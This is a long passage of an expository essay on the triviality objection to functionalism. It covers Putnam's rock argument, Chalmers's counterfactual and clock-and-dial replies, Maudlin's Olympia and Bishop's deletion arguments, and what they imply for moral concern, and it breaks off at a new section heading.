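# The triviality objection to functionalism and what it means for moral concern

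## Functionalism, implementation and moral concern

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role: what causes it, which other states it leads to, and what behaviour it produces. What the system is made of does not matter. The view became prominent in the last third of the twentieth century, largely through the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, and it suits people who think that animals very unlike us, or even machines, could have minds. The triviality objection is that functionalism attributes minds to far too many things. A rock passes through an enormous number of physical states, and critics argue that if one may group those states however one likes, the rock has the same organisation as a thinking brain.

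Whether they are right depends on what it takes for a physical thing to have an organisation, which is a technical question.

### Pain as a causal role

Pain is the usual example. In the deliberately simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. If the firing of certain nerve fibres, the C-fibres, plays this role in humans, then humans are in pain when their C-fibres fire. A Martian made of silicon would be in pain when it was in a quite different physical state with matching causes and effects.

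Behaviourists had tried to define mental states by behaviour alone, but no mental state leads to any particular behaviour by itself. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block explains that a person who wants something may not take the step that would get it, because she does not know that the step would work. Functionalists therefore define mental states together, by their relations to one another as well as to stimuli and behaviour.

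Block illustrates the technique with a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing the words "pain" and "worry" with variables gives a definition of pain that contains no mental words. A creature is in pain if there are two states such that skin damage causes the first, the first causes both the "ouch" and the second, the second causes brow-wrinkling, and the creature is in the first. Block points out that it would be easy to build a gadget with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that met this definition but felt nothing. Functionalists would agree, since the toy theory is far too simple. They bet that the same procedure leaves nothing out when applied to some much richer psychological theory.

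The definition opens with "there are two states such that" and puts no limit on what sort of thing a state may be.

Functionalism was attractive because it leaves open which physical states realise a mental state. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, asks what all pains have in common that makes them pains. One answer is a type of brain state. Putnam argued against this answer in *The Nature of Mental States*, a 1967 paper. Its defenders would have to find a physical-chemical state that the brain of a mammal, a reptile and an octopus could each be in, and that no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved into nearly identical structures from different kinds of cells. But the brain-state theory covers every psychological state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger,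 had different physical correlates in the two animals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one did. This is the argument from multiple realisability, which holds that different physical states can realise the same mental state in different creatures.

The argument has force because it is hard to think of any interesting physical property that all the possible realisers of a mental state share and that nothing else has. Block warns against reading it as a point about materials, since things made of different materials can still share a physical property, as wood and metal do when they have the same temperature.

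Putnam also considered that a brain-state theorist could reply by joining the mammal's state and the octopus's state with an "or" and calling the result one physical state. He dismissed this as ad hoc and not worth taking seriously. The triviality objection relies on the same device of joining unlike physical states with an "or".

### Automata and mappings

Putnam stated his proposal in terms of abstract machines, but functionalism does not require this, since a causal role need not be computational. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, asks defenders and critics of functionalism or computationalism to be clear about which of the two their evidence bears on. Computational functionalism is the more specific view that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind or a given mental state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*,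 calls this view's central claim computational sufficiency: there is a class of automata such that anything implementing one of them has a mind. He adds that the ambitions of artificial intelligence rest on a claim of this kind.

The simplest automaton to work with is the finite-state automaton (FSA), an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents.

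| Coin | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

When someone inserts two nickels, the machine goes from S1 to S2 and back to S1, releasing a Coke after the second coin. S2 is in effect the state of having received five cents. The table leaves open what S1 and S2 physically are, so they could be two positions of a lever or two levels of charge. Block notes that they could have virtually any nature, even a non-physical one, as long as they relate to the coins, the Cokes and each other as the table specifies. No functionalist thinks that a vending machine wants a nickel, but computational functionalists make the same kind of claim about states such as pain and hunger, using an immensely larger table.

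Without the coins and the Cokes, the machine is an inputless FSA, whose current state alone determines its next state. The smallest one worth discussing has two states, 0 and 1, and moves from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0.

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that it carries out. The least demanding account of it uses a mapping, an assignment of physical states to the formal states of the computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this simple mapping account goes back to Putnam's papers of the 1960s. It has two conditions. There must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the formal states, and the physical changes must mirror the formal ones. In symbols, let f be the mapping and let δ be the automaton's rule, so that δ(s) is the state that follows s. Whenever the system passes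 from physical state p to the next physical state p′, the account requires that

f(p′) = δ(f(p)).

It makes no difference whether one first moves forward in time and then translates, or first translates and then applies the rule.

A physical object has vastly more states than an automaton, usually a continuum of them, so the mapping has to group many physical states together. *Computation in Context (2024)* states the account in two steps, first grouping the microphysical states into types and then mapping the types to the formal states. Most of the trouble comes from the grouping. In *The Swapping Constraint*, Henry Ian Schiller looks for what it takes for two physical states to implement the same computational state in a non-trivial way. The simple mapping account requires only that somebody's mapping puts them together.

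The encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. Each step obeys the rules of the two-state automaton, so on the simple mapping account the rock has implemented it. On that account, the same warming also implements other automata, such as one with three states in which A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. For this automaton, we map T to A, T+1 to B, T+2 to C and T+3 to A.

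### The objection

With these definitions in place, the triviality objection is short:

1. Having the right organisation is sufficient for having a mind.
2. Having a mapping onto an automaton is sufficient for having that automaton's organisation.
3. Nearly every physical object has a mapping onto whichever automaton the right organisation turns out to be.
4. So nearly every physical object has a mind.

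Premise 1 is computational sufficiency and premise 2 is the simple mapping account. The warming rock makes premise 3 look plausible for tiny automata. For large ones, the best-known supports are a proof published in 1988 by Putnam, who was by then a critic of functionalism, and John Searle's claim that what a thing computes depends on how an observer interprets it. An earlier example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Ian Hinckfuss, is a pail of water that contains so much microscopic activity that some of it might, by chance, briefly match a human being's program.

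In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Oron Shagrir states the threat as two claims, that almost every physical system implements every finite computation and that the right computational structure suffices for a mind. This is the same argument with premises 2 and 3 combined. Keeping them separate makes it easier to see which premise a functionalist could give up.

Putnam came close to the objection in 1967. He proposed that every organism capable of feeling pain has at least one description of a suitable kind as a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose rules give the chance of each next state. He added in a parenthesis that everything is a probabilistic automaton "under some Description". He took this to show that one of his conditions was redundant, and did not pursue it further. The remark is harmless as long as descriptions of the suitable kind are rare, which the triviality objection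 in effect denies.

Even without any inference about the minds of rocks, the objection leads to a milder conclusion that would be nearly as damaging. If every object implements every computation, then implementing a certain computation does not distinguish a brain from a pail of water, and a psychologist who explains memory or vision by the brain's computations has explained very little.

According to Chalmers, if Putnam's result were correct, we would have to either embrace an extreme form of panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, or reject computational sufficiency. The first option accepts the argument's conclusion, and the second rejects functionalism, at least in its computational form. Someone who takes the second still has to explain what an octopus's pain has in common with a human's. The remaining option is to tighten premise 2, so that a system needs more than a mapping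 to have an organisation. Premise 3 is hard to reject on its own, because a mapping is only an assignment. Anyone who denies that the rock has the required mapping is proposing a rule about which assignments count, which revises premise 2.

Any such rule can err in two ways, which Block called chauvinism and liberalism. A theory of mind is chauvinist if it withholds mental properties from things that have them, and liberal if it ascribes them to things that lack them. Functionalists accuse brain-state theorists of chauvinism, for excluding creatures that have minds but no brains, and behaviourists of liberalism. Block made both charges against functionalism. He imagined a body that looks like yours from the outside but has a hollow head full of little men. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only task is to press a certain button and change the card from G to M when a certain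 light comes on. Together the men carry out the whole machine table that describes you, but Block doubted that the resulting system has a mind. He also argued that any version of functionalism narrow enough to avoid such cases becomes chauvinist.

The little men in Block's robot produce its organisation by what they do, and if one were removed, some square of the machine table would go unfilled. The rock has its organisation only because someone has drawn up a mapping that assigns it. The triviality objection therefore accuses functionalism of liberalism with almost no limit on which things count as having minds. A functionalist might accept that Block's robot has a mind and still be unable to accept that every rock has one.

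### Why moral concern needs an answer

A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. People disagree about what makes something a moral patient, and the objection doesn't threaten every view. If only human beings count, or all living things do, rocks are excluded whether or not they have mental states. But many people think that a being counts because it can suffer, enjoy things or want them, and those are mental states. If functionalism is also true, the moral patients are the things with the right organisation, and premises 2 and 3 imply that these include gravel.

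The new patients' moral status could not guide action, which is a bigger problem than their number. In the warming rock example, we can swap the labels so that T and T+2 map to 1, and T+1 and T+3 map to 0. The rules still hold, and the simple mapping account gives no reason to prefer either version. Two states are far too few for a mind, but premise 3 might also be true of automata large enough to matter, including some whose states have valence, meaning that they are good or bad for the one who has them. If so, the rock is in agony under one mapping and delighted under another at the same moment, and both mappings are equally correct. Breaking the rock would not change this, because the pieces would still have enough physical states for the same mappings. Every object would qualify for concern in every possible way, whatever anyone did to it.

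So anyone who bases moral patienthood on mental states, and holds a functionalist view of those states, needs a way to rule out some mappings. If the rule is too strict, it could exclude an octopus's pain because octopus nervous systems are laid out differently from ours, while a rule that is too lax would divert care from things that have welfare to things that don't.

Doubt about functionalism reduces the problem but does not remove it. Someone who thinks functionalism has a one-in-five chance of being true, and who wants to give possible minds moral weight in proportion to their probability, still has to know which things would have minds if functionalism were true.

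## Putnam's argument that a rock implements every automaton

Before Putnam's argument about the rock, Ian Hinckfuss raised the example of a pail of water in 1978, during a discussion at a conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy. William Lycan put it into print in 1981. As Lycan understood it, the pail would match a human being only by luck, and only for a short while. This doesn't threaten functionalism much, because such luck is extremely rare, and a functionalist could even accept that the pail would have a mind for a second or two.

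Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes the pail in a way that takes the luck out. A bucket of water standing in the sun has the organisation of a human agent under a suitable categorisation of its states. If so, any bucket will do at any time, provided that the categorisation exists. Hinckfuss's example gives no method for finding it. Putnam provided one, for a certain kind of automaton, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. (Searle, who made a similar claim about the wall behind him, gave no proof.)

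### The proof

Putnam's theorem is that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti, *What is a physical realization*, 2017). An open system is one that is not shielded from its surroundings, such as a rock, a bucket or a brain. The automata are finite-state automata (FSAs) that take no input.

The proof depends mainly on what Putnam called the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, which is that an ordinary system is in a different maximal state at every moment. A maximal state is the system's total state, specified in perfect physical detail. Electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks in its surroundings are always reaching a rock, even when it looks unchanged, and Putnam argued that these prevent it from ever returning to exactly the same state. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*,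 restates this in terms of phase space, the space of all possible values of the rock's physical parameters. The rock traces a path through this space over time, and if Putnam's principle is true, the path contains no loops.

The principle isn't certain. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel one another and leave a system in a cycle. He doesn't press the objection, because a theorem about every system that doesn't repeat itself would still be strong. Putnam also assumed that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, which Shagrir finds fairly natural, at least in classical physics.

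Putnam then considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and divides the time into seven one-minute intervals. He defines s1 as the set of all the maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01, s2 as the corresponding set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Since the rock never returns to a maximal state, these sets do not overlap, and the rock is in exactly one of s1 to s7 at any given time.

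Putnam's automaton moves from A to B and from B to A, so over seven steps it has to go through ABABABA. To find this in the rock, he defines two larger physical states:

a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6

Putnam maps a to A and b to B. During the seven minutes, the rock goes through abababa, which the mapping turns into ABABABA, the required sequence.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
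|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Putnam's automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| A four-state automaton | W | X | Y | Z | Y | Z | Y |

The bottom row shows an automaton with different rules, in which W leads to X, X to Y, Y to Z, and Z back to Y. The same rock implements this automaton during the same seven minutes if we map s1 to W, s2 to X, "s3 or s5 or s7" to Y, and "s4 or s6" to Z. The same procedure works for any inputless automaton. We use the rules to work out which formal states must occur and in what order, write them alongside the rock's successive physical states, and join with an "or" all the physical states with the same label. If the automaton needs a million steps, we divide the seven minutes into a million intervals of less than half a millisecond each.

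The warming rock was a special case because its temperature happened to rise in even steps. Putnam's construction requires only that the rock never be in the same total state twice.

The state a is a fixed set of physical conditions, and the times only identify its members, as one might identify a group of people by who was in a certain room at noon. Chalmers therefore considers it a misreading to object that a and b are not real states because their meaning changes from minute to minute. Another common objection is that a and b are unnatural, since their members have nothing in common. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out a and b. Sprevak adds that there is nothing wrong with disjunctive states as such. A rock can have the same electric charge or thermal energy in widely separated regions of phase space, and the computational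 states of an ordinary PC are disjunctions of electrical signals in different components.

If Putnam's theorem holds, it causes problems beyond the question of whether rocks have minds. Shagrir observes that computer scientists' efforts to find faster algorithms, for instance for factorising large numbers, would be redundant, because a rock would already implement the slow and fast algorithms together. The theorem also applies to brains. Shagrir notes in his earlier paper that, if Putnam is right, my brain implements infinitely many organisations besides the one I think of as mine. If the right organisation is enough for a mind, I should have every possible mind at once.

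### What the rock would have done

The rock does go through the sequence abababa between 12:00 and 12:07. Chalmers replies that implementing an automaton takes more than this, because the automaton's rules also specify what would have happened under other conditions.

"If the system is in p, it goes into q" can mean two things. It may mean only that, on every occasion during the period when the system was in p, q came next. Logicians call this a material conditional. A coincidence can make it true, and if the system was never in p at all, it is true automatically, because there was no occasion on which q failed to follow. A strong conditional is a claim about what would happen:

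If the system were in p, it would go into q, however it came to be in p.

Chalmers allows that one might set aside extraordinary circumstances in the environment, and he says at one point that the claim should hold in all situations "or perhaps most". But he requires the connection to be lawful. He compares it with gravity, which would not be a law if masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

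Strong conditionals lead to a stricter definition of implementation. A physical system implements an inputless FSA over a period if there is a mapping f from its physical states onto the formal states of the FSA such that, for every transition P → Q in the FSA's rules:

if the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = P, this causes it to go into a physical state q with f(q) = Q.

The "if" condition is strong because "onto" means that every formal state must have some physical state mapped to it, including formal states that never occur. The simple mapping account required only that the physical changes that took place match the rules.

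Putnam's rock fails the stricter test in two ways, and the first concerns the transitions it did go through. The states s1 to s7 contain only the maximal states that the rock was actually in that day. Suppose a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. The rock would have been very slightly cooler, so it would have passed through other maximal states, and these would almost certainly belong to none of s1 to s7. The mapping would then have assigned the rock no formal state. Sprevak suggests that even one extra photon would be enough, or the Sun being a centimetre further away. The rock is an open system, and Putnam relied on outside influences to establish that it is never in the same maximal state twice, but those same influences make the transition from a to b unreliable.

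Putnam tried to show that the rock's transition from state a to state b was causal and not just a sequence. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in a at a certain time and knows the conditions at the rock's boundary at that time. Because the fields are continuous, this being could work out the rock's exact maximal state. From that state, the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times, it could then work out that the rock would be in b during the next minute. Chalmers objects to the use of the later boundary conditions, which include everything that will reach the rock from outside during that minute. Once they are given, the rock can't do anything else. The argument needed to show, without using information about the future, that being in a leads to b.

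The second failure concerns transitions that did not take place. Suppose that the automaton's rules say that A leads to B and B to A, but also that C leads to D and D to E. A run that starts in A will never reach C. But anything that implements this automaton would have gone into D if it had been in C. Putnam's construction does not establish this for the rock, since it maps no physical state to C. We could pick some physical state that the rock was never in and call it C, but there would be no reason to expect the rock to go from there into anything we had called D. The rock matches one trace of the automaton, which is the sequence of states on a single run. Chalmers credits this observation to Joseph O'Rourke.

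Chalmers argues that the states a machine never reaches matter because automata often have rules for more than one starting state, and a machine of any practical interest won't go through all its states on one run. Sprevak points out that a device is an adding machine only if it would also have given the right answers to sums that nobody happened to enter.

Putnam did discuss counterfactuals in the body of his book, but of a different kind. On David Lewis's analysis of causation, a causes b only if b would not have happened without a. Judging this requires looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which a is absent, and Putnam thought that "similar" and "possible world" were even vaguer than the notion they were meant to explain. This is a fair complaint about Lewis, but it doesn't apply to the strong conditional, which covers every situation in which the system is in state a,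 however different from the actual one, and so doesn't involve comparing worlds for similarity.

### A clock and a dial

According to Sprevak, Chalmers at first presented requirements of this kind as sufficient to answer triviality arguments, and many others at the time agreed. Chalmers then found a way around his own objections to them.

Chalmers repairs the argument using two ordinary components, a clock and a dial. A clock is a part of the system that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever its surroundings are like. A dial is a part that has as many different states as needed and stays in whichever one it is put into. He proves that every physical system containing both implements every inputless FSA, even on the stricter definition.

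A small automaton with five states shows how this works. Its rules are that A leads to B, B to A, C to D, D to C, and E to A. The notation [i, j] stands for the physical state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. If the clock starts at 1 and the dial is at 1, the system goes from [1,1] to [2,1], then [3,1] and [4,1]. If the dial had been at 2, it would have gone from [1,2] to [2,2] and so on.

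We begin with the run that actually takes place, with the dial at 1. We map [1,1] to A and follow the rules, which gives A, B, A, B. C, D and E still have no physical states, so we choose C, map [1,2] to it, and follow the rules along the second dial setting, which gives C, D, C, D. Only E is left, so we map [1,3] to it and follow the rules along the third setting, which gives E, A, B, A.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
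|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |
| Dial at 3 | E | A | B | A |

Finally, we join the physical states that share a label with "or". The physical state for A is "[1,1] or [3,1] or [2,3] or [4,3]", the one for B is "[2,1] or [4,1] or [3,3]", and so on. Putnam joined states in the same way, but here we include states from possible runs as well as the actual one.

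Both objections now fail. The clock is reliable, so a passing cloud makes no difference to the transitions. States C, D and E never occur while the dial is at 1, but each has a corresponding physical state from which the system would make the correct transition. For example, if the system were in [3,2], which maps to C, it would go into [4,2], which maps to D.

The construction does not yet determine what follows the states in the last column, where the clock is at 4. Resetting the clock to 1 would not work. The state [4,3] maps to A and should lead to B, but it would lead to [1,3], which maps to E. Chalmers deals with this by assuming a clock that has an infinite sequence of states and never repeats, so each row of the table goes on forever and infinitely many physical states map to each formal state. He thinks this assumption is fairly realistic, since most continuous systems probably contain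 such a clock.

The theorem in this form is a little weaker than Putnam's because it covers only systems that have a clock and a dial, but that excludes very few systems. Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a rock's clock, and marks on the rock as its dial. Sprevak thinks that almost every system we are interested in already has both, and that we can supply them to any that doesn't by putting a wristwatch inside it.

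The clock-and-dial construction is more damaging than Putnam's original proof in one respect. Putnam's mapping is tied to a single run, which makes it easy to dismiss as a coincidence described afterwards. The clock-and-dial mapping is lawful, so it would still hold on another day and in different conditions. Yet the watch contributes hardly anything to the result. It ticks and its dial stays where someone left it, whether we are looking for the five-state automaton above or one with five billion states. All the differences between those automata are in the table of labels, which we filled in by following the rules ourselves. *Computation in Context* reports that philosophers now widely regard the simple mapping account as untenable. Adding strong conditionals does not rescue it for automata of this kind, because the mapping still supplies the organisation.

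### Too little structure

Chalmers concludes that inputless FSAs are the wrong sort of automaton for describing a mind, because they have almost no structure for a physical system to match. He doesn't take this to show that computational functionalism is false.

Chalmers is right about the structure of inputless FSAs. Each state has exactly one successor and the number of states is finite, so a run from any state must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from then on the sequence repeats. Every such automaton therefore consists of one or more loops, sometimes with unbranching paths leading into them. The five-state automaton has a loop of A and B, with E leading into it, and a separate loop of C and D. An automaton with five billion states can differ only in having longer loops and paths, or more of them. He adds that the theory of computation hardly ever uses inputless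 FSAs because they are so trivial.

Unlike an automaton without inputs, a mind can go through different sequences of states depending on what happens to it. If the phone had rung at breakfast, your day would have gone differently, and a description that omits such possibilities omits most of what your mind can do. Chalmers remarks that a wind-up toy, or a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system. When an automaton has inputs, a state can have several possible successors, as S1 does in Block's Coke machine. If you insert only nickels, one at every step, and ignore the Cokes, the machine just alternates between two states, which a rock can match.

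Functionalists had a reason to reject inputless automata before Putnam published anything about rocks. Even Block's toy definition of pain mentions skin damage and a cry of "ouch", and an automaton with no inputs or outputs has no place for either. Such an automaton specifies only the order of its states, and no functionalist thought that was all there was to being in pain. Putnam's theorem is more or less true of these automata, but functionalists who define mental states by their relations to stimuli and behaviour were never committed to saying that any of them has a mind.

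Someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed, however, seems to have no inputs or outputs, and may still have a rich mental life. If a mind requires an automaton with inputs, it may seem that this person can't have a mind. Chalmers responds that such a person does implement an automaton with inputs, but isn't receiving any. If something stimulated the visual cortex, the person's internal state would change appropriately. The inputs are then signals arriving at the cortex, not light arriving at the eye. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes the boundary of the mind movable, and anyone who moves it has to say how far in it can go before there are no inputs left.

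The diagnosis also assumes that what a system would have done in other circumstances is part of what makes it a mind. Chalmers finds this obvious for the videotape, but he acknowledges that Tim Maudlin had questioned whether possibilities that never occur could matter to conscious experience. Someone who shares Maudlin's doubt won't be satisfied by the reply that a rock has matched only one run, since a person's experience over any period also consists of only one run.

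For those who accept the assumption, the rock proof does not support premise 3 of the triviality objection where support is needed, because Putnam and Chalmers have found mappings only onto automata that are too simple to be the right one for a mind. Putnam said that he could not extend the result to automata with inputs and outputs of specified physical kinds, because a rock lacks the organs for them. Shagrir disagrees with Chalmers about what computation is, but still thinks that Chalmers's account of implementation, perhaps with some modifications, avoids the worst consequences of the triviality results. He is less satisfied with how it handles the problem about brains, and argues that even under Chalmers's conditions one could build a physical system that implements two equally complex automata at once, each sufficient for a mind. Chalmers is willing to accept that one physical system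 can have two minds, and gives the example of a powerful future computer running two AI programs at the same time.

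## Whether possibilities that never occur can matter

Chalmers's reply to Putnam relies on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise, such as a cloud covering the sun at 12:03. The reply is still in use, and *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) puts it first among the constraints that might stop everything from implementing everything.

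The requirement is hard to fault for ordinary devices. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that computers are useful only because we can rely on these counterfactuals. Pain is a harder case because it happens at a particular time. It is natural to think that whether you are in pain now depends only on what is happening in you now, not on possibilities that never occur.

### Maudlin's lazy machine

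Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued that a computational theory of consciousness needs three claims that cannot all be true:

- For any experience, there is a program and an input such that every machine running that program on that input has the experience.
- Nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out a non-trivial computation.
- What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

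The third claim is the supervenience thesis. Maudlin supports it by noting that stimulating a brain produces pains and visual experiences at the time of the stimulation. He needs the thesis only to show that an inert object, which does not interact with a system, can neither give the system an experience nor take one away.

Maudlin's argument does not rely on a feeling that some materials can't be conscious. He finds it no harder to understand how water in pipes could have a toothache than how neurons could. He also requires every change of state to be a real physical change, which rules out the kind of trick that made Putnam's rock look suspicious. A rock on a table does not change state just because the clock has moved from 12:00 to 12:01. He then looks for the machine that could be conscious with the least physical activity.

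Maudlin's programs run on Turing machines. A Turing machine has a list of internal states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape is enough to produce a toothache, and that a machine called Klara runs it. Klara can be made of anything. He imagines clockwork, perhaps as big as the solar system, with a row of water troughs for a tape. Each trough stores one symbol by being full or empty.

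Maudlin first rearranges the troughs in a row, in the order Klara visits them. He gives Klara a map of the new arrangement, so its computation is unaffected. If Klara returns to a trough it has already used, Maudlin puts an extra trough at the later place in the row and connects it to the original with a pipe, so they always hold the same symbol.

Klara's run on this tape now goes straight from left to right, so a much simpler device can copy it. Maudlin uses a mechanical arm that travels along the row, filling troughs with a hose and emptying them by knocking against rods attached to their drain plugs. Because we know what Klara did at each trough, we can arrange the rods, and some barriers to divert the water, so that the arm makes the same changes in the same order. But it would make those changes whatever the troughs contained. At most it is computing a function that gives the same output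 for every input, and no computationalist would want to say that this is enough for a toothache.

The last step restores the missing counterfactuals. Maudlin gives each trough a float and latches it at the height the water will have when the arm arrives, if everything goes as it did for Klara. The arm releases the latch as it passes, so the float moves only if the water is at a different level. A chain connects each float to a separate copy of Klara. A block of wood between the copy's gears holds it in the state Klara would have been in at that step. If the float moves, it pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and the arm stops. One more copy takes over if the arm reaches the end of the row.

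Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia, after a character in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. Olympia would do what Klara would do on any tape, so it satisfies the strong conditionals. But on the original tape, the arm carries out every step, while no float moves, the chains hang slack, and every copy of Klara stands still.

By the first claim, Olympia has a toothache during this run. If we remove the copies of Klara, only the arm is left, and by the second claim the arm has no toothache. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by the third claim the experience should be the same too.

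*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) says that the argument relies on an unstated assumption that Olympia is too simple to be conscious. Maudlin comes close to stating it, since the second claim excludes anything that performs only a trivial computation. A computationalist could give up that claim and say that the arm by itself has a toothache. But then replaying a run would be enough for an experience, and computationalists could no longer dismiss Putnam's rock because it matches only a single run.

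Maudlin expected most of the resistance to target the supervenience thesis. A critic might say that Olympia with the copies and Olympia without them differ in their counterfactuals, and therefore in their physical activity. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If we launch the ball in exactly the same way each time, it takes the same path, and removing pins it never touches changes nothing that happens. The removal does change where the ball would have gone after a different launch. So the counterfactuals can change without any change in the physical process.

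He then describes smaller and smaller changes that would disable Olympia's counterfactuals. We could hang a thin strip of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara, without it touching anything, so that the gears would jam if they started to turn. Or we could let the chains rust over many runs until they would snap if a float pulled them. A computationalist has to say that Olympia's toothache stops on the first run after the chains have become too weak, although no float has ever pulled one.

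The argument can also be made without imaginary machinery. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods, and the same neurons fire in the same pattern both times. Between the two periods, a connection that played no part in either is cut. The researchers would surely conclude that the person had the same experience twice, but a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been unconscious the second time. The computationalist can reply that the program for the experience is not so detailed that one unused connection matters, but the problem returns if enough of them are cut.

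The brain case is stronger than Olympia in one respect. To say that Olympia runs Klara's program, Maudlin has to define its states with an "or". Olympia is in a given state if a working copy of Klara is in it, or if the arm is passing a trough at which Klara would have been in it. A computationalist who rejects this definition can say that Olympia never ran the program, and so never had a toothache to lose. The computationalist can't say the same about the brain, because the brain case doesn't rely on an unusual definition.

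### Deleting what a program never uses

Mark Bishop, a cybernetics researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) by removing parts of a program. He starts with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that moves to the next of three positions every second unless someone applies a brake. Each position has two possible successors if we don't know what the brake will do, but if we know it will stay off, a wheel starting at position 1 can only go 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. Without the branches, the wheel resembles the inputless automata that Putnam's construction can match. A car's mileage counter would also match this sequence if we grouped its readings as Putnam grouped the rock's states.

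Likewise, a program of any size has only one possible trace once we fix its input for a limited period. Bishop claims that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of any given program on a given input. He does not try to defend Putnam's broader claim that every open system implements every automaton. If going through the trace were enough for experience, there would be experiences in every rock and puddle, which Bishop calls "ubiquitous little 'pixies'" in *Dancing with Pixies*. He takes this to be absurd and concludes that running a program does not produce experience.

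Chalmers answers that a trace is not enough, since the rock lacks the branches. So Bishop needs to show that the branches make no difference to experience. He imagines a robot, R1, whose program copies the fine-grained organisation of a system we know to be conscious. R1 looks at a red square throughout and repeatedly reports its colour. We then delete the branches its program doesn't take, one at a time, until we have a robot, R2, that can only go through the sequence R1 went through. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must have faded or stopped somewhere in between. But each robot in the series differs from the one before only in lacking some instructions that neither ever executes.

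Bishop modelled this on one of Chalmers's own arguments, in which the neurons of a brain are replaced one by one with chips that do the same job. Chalmers thought it implausible that experience would fade along the way. He replied to Bishop that the cases differ, because R1 is sensitive to its input and R2 "merely acts like a clockwork toy". He takes the same view of the videotape of his life. Each chip preserves the system's organisation, while each deleted branch changes it, so Chalmers can consistently say that experience survives the chips but not the deletions.

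Bishop argues that experience doesn't depend on sensitivity to input. He imagines that damage to R1's camera connection leaves an image of a red square permanently in its memory. R1 will now report red whatever is in front of it, but its program and the data it reads are the same as before, so its experience should be the same too, rather like a hallucination. This seems right, but the damaged robot would still have reported a different colour if the contents of its memory had been different. It has lost its sensitivity to the world but kept its internal branches, much like the paralysed person in Chalmers's example. R2 has lost both, so the example doesn't show that R2's experience would be the same as R1's.

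R2 also differs from the rock. Deleting branches from R1 leaves a machine with a processor and a memory, in which one stored value still affects another. The rock has only a sequence of states that we have labelled to match. So even if R2 sees red, we can conclude that the rock does too only if the order of the labels is all that matters.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and other systems, gives a version of the deletion argument on his website Reducing Suffering that makes this gap easier to see. He imagines running a complicated program R, which is conscious by Chalmers's standards, on a fixed input X. Since X is fixed, we can write the values R would have read from its sensors directly into the program, giving R′. Many tests in R′ have only one possible result, so we can remove the branches that never run, giving R″. On Chalmers's view, R″ should be less conscious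 than R, although on input X it performs roughly the same operations, apart from some checking. Tomasik shares Bishop's doubts about this.

A heating program is much too simple to be conscious, but it shows what each change does. Let X be a temperature of 15 degrees.

| Program | Instructions |
|---|---|
| R | Read the temperature. Subtract it from 20. If the result is positive, run the heater for 2 minutes per degree; if it is negative, open the window. |
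| R′ | Take the temperature to be 15. Subtract it from 20. If the result is positive, run the heater for 2 minutes per degree; if it is negative, open the window. |
| R″ | Subtract 15 from 20. Run the heater for 2 minutes per degree. |
| A recording | Run the heater for 10 minutes. |

Tomasik's argument stops at R″, which still subtracts and multiplies, and the result of the subtraction affects how long the heater runs, while the recording does neither calculation. One can reasonably think that nothing important is lost between R and R″ and that almost everything is lost in the last row, where Olympia's arm and the rock belong.

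### Active and idle parts

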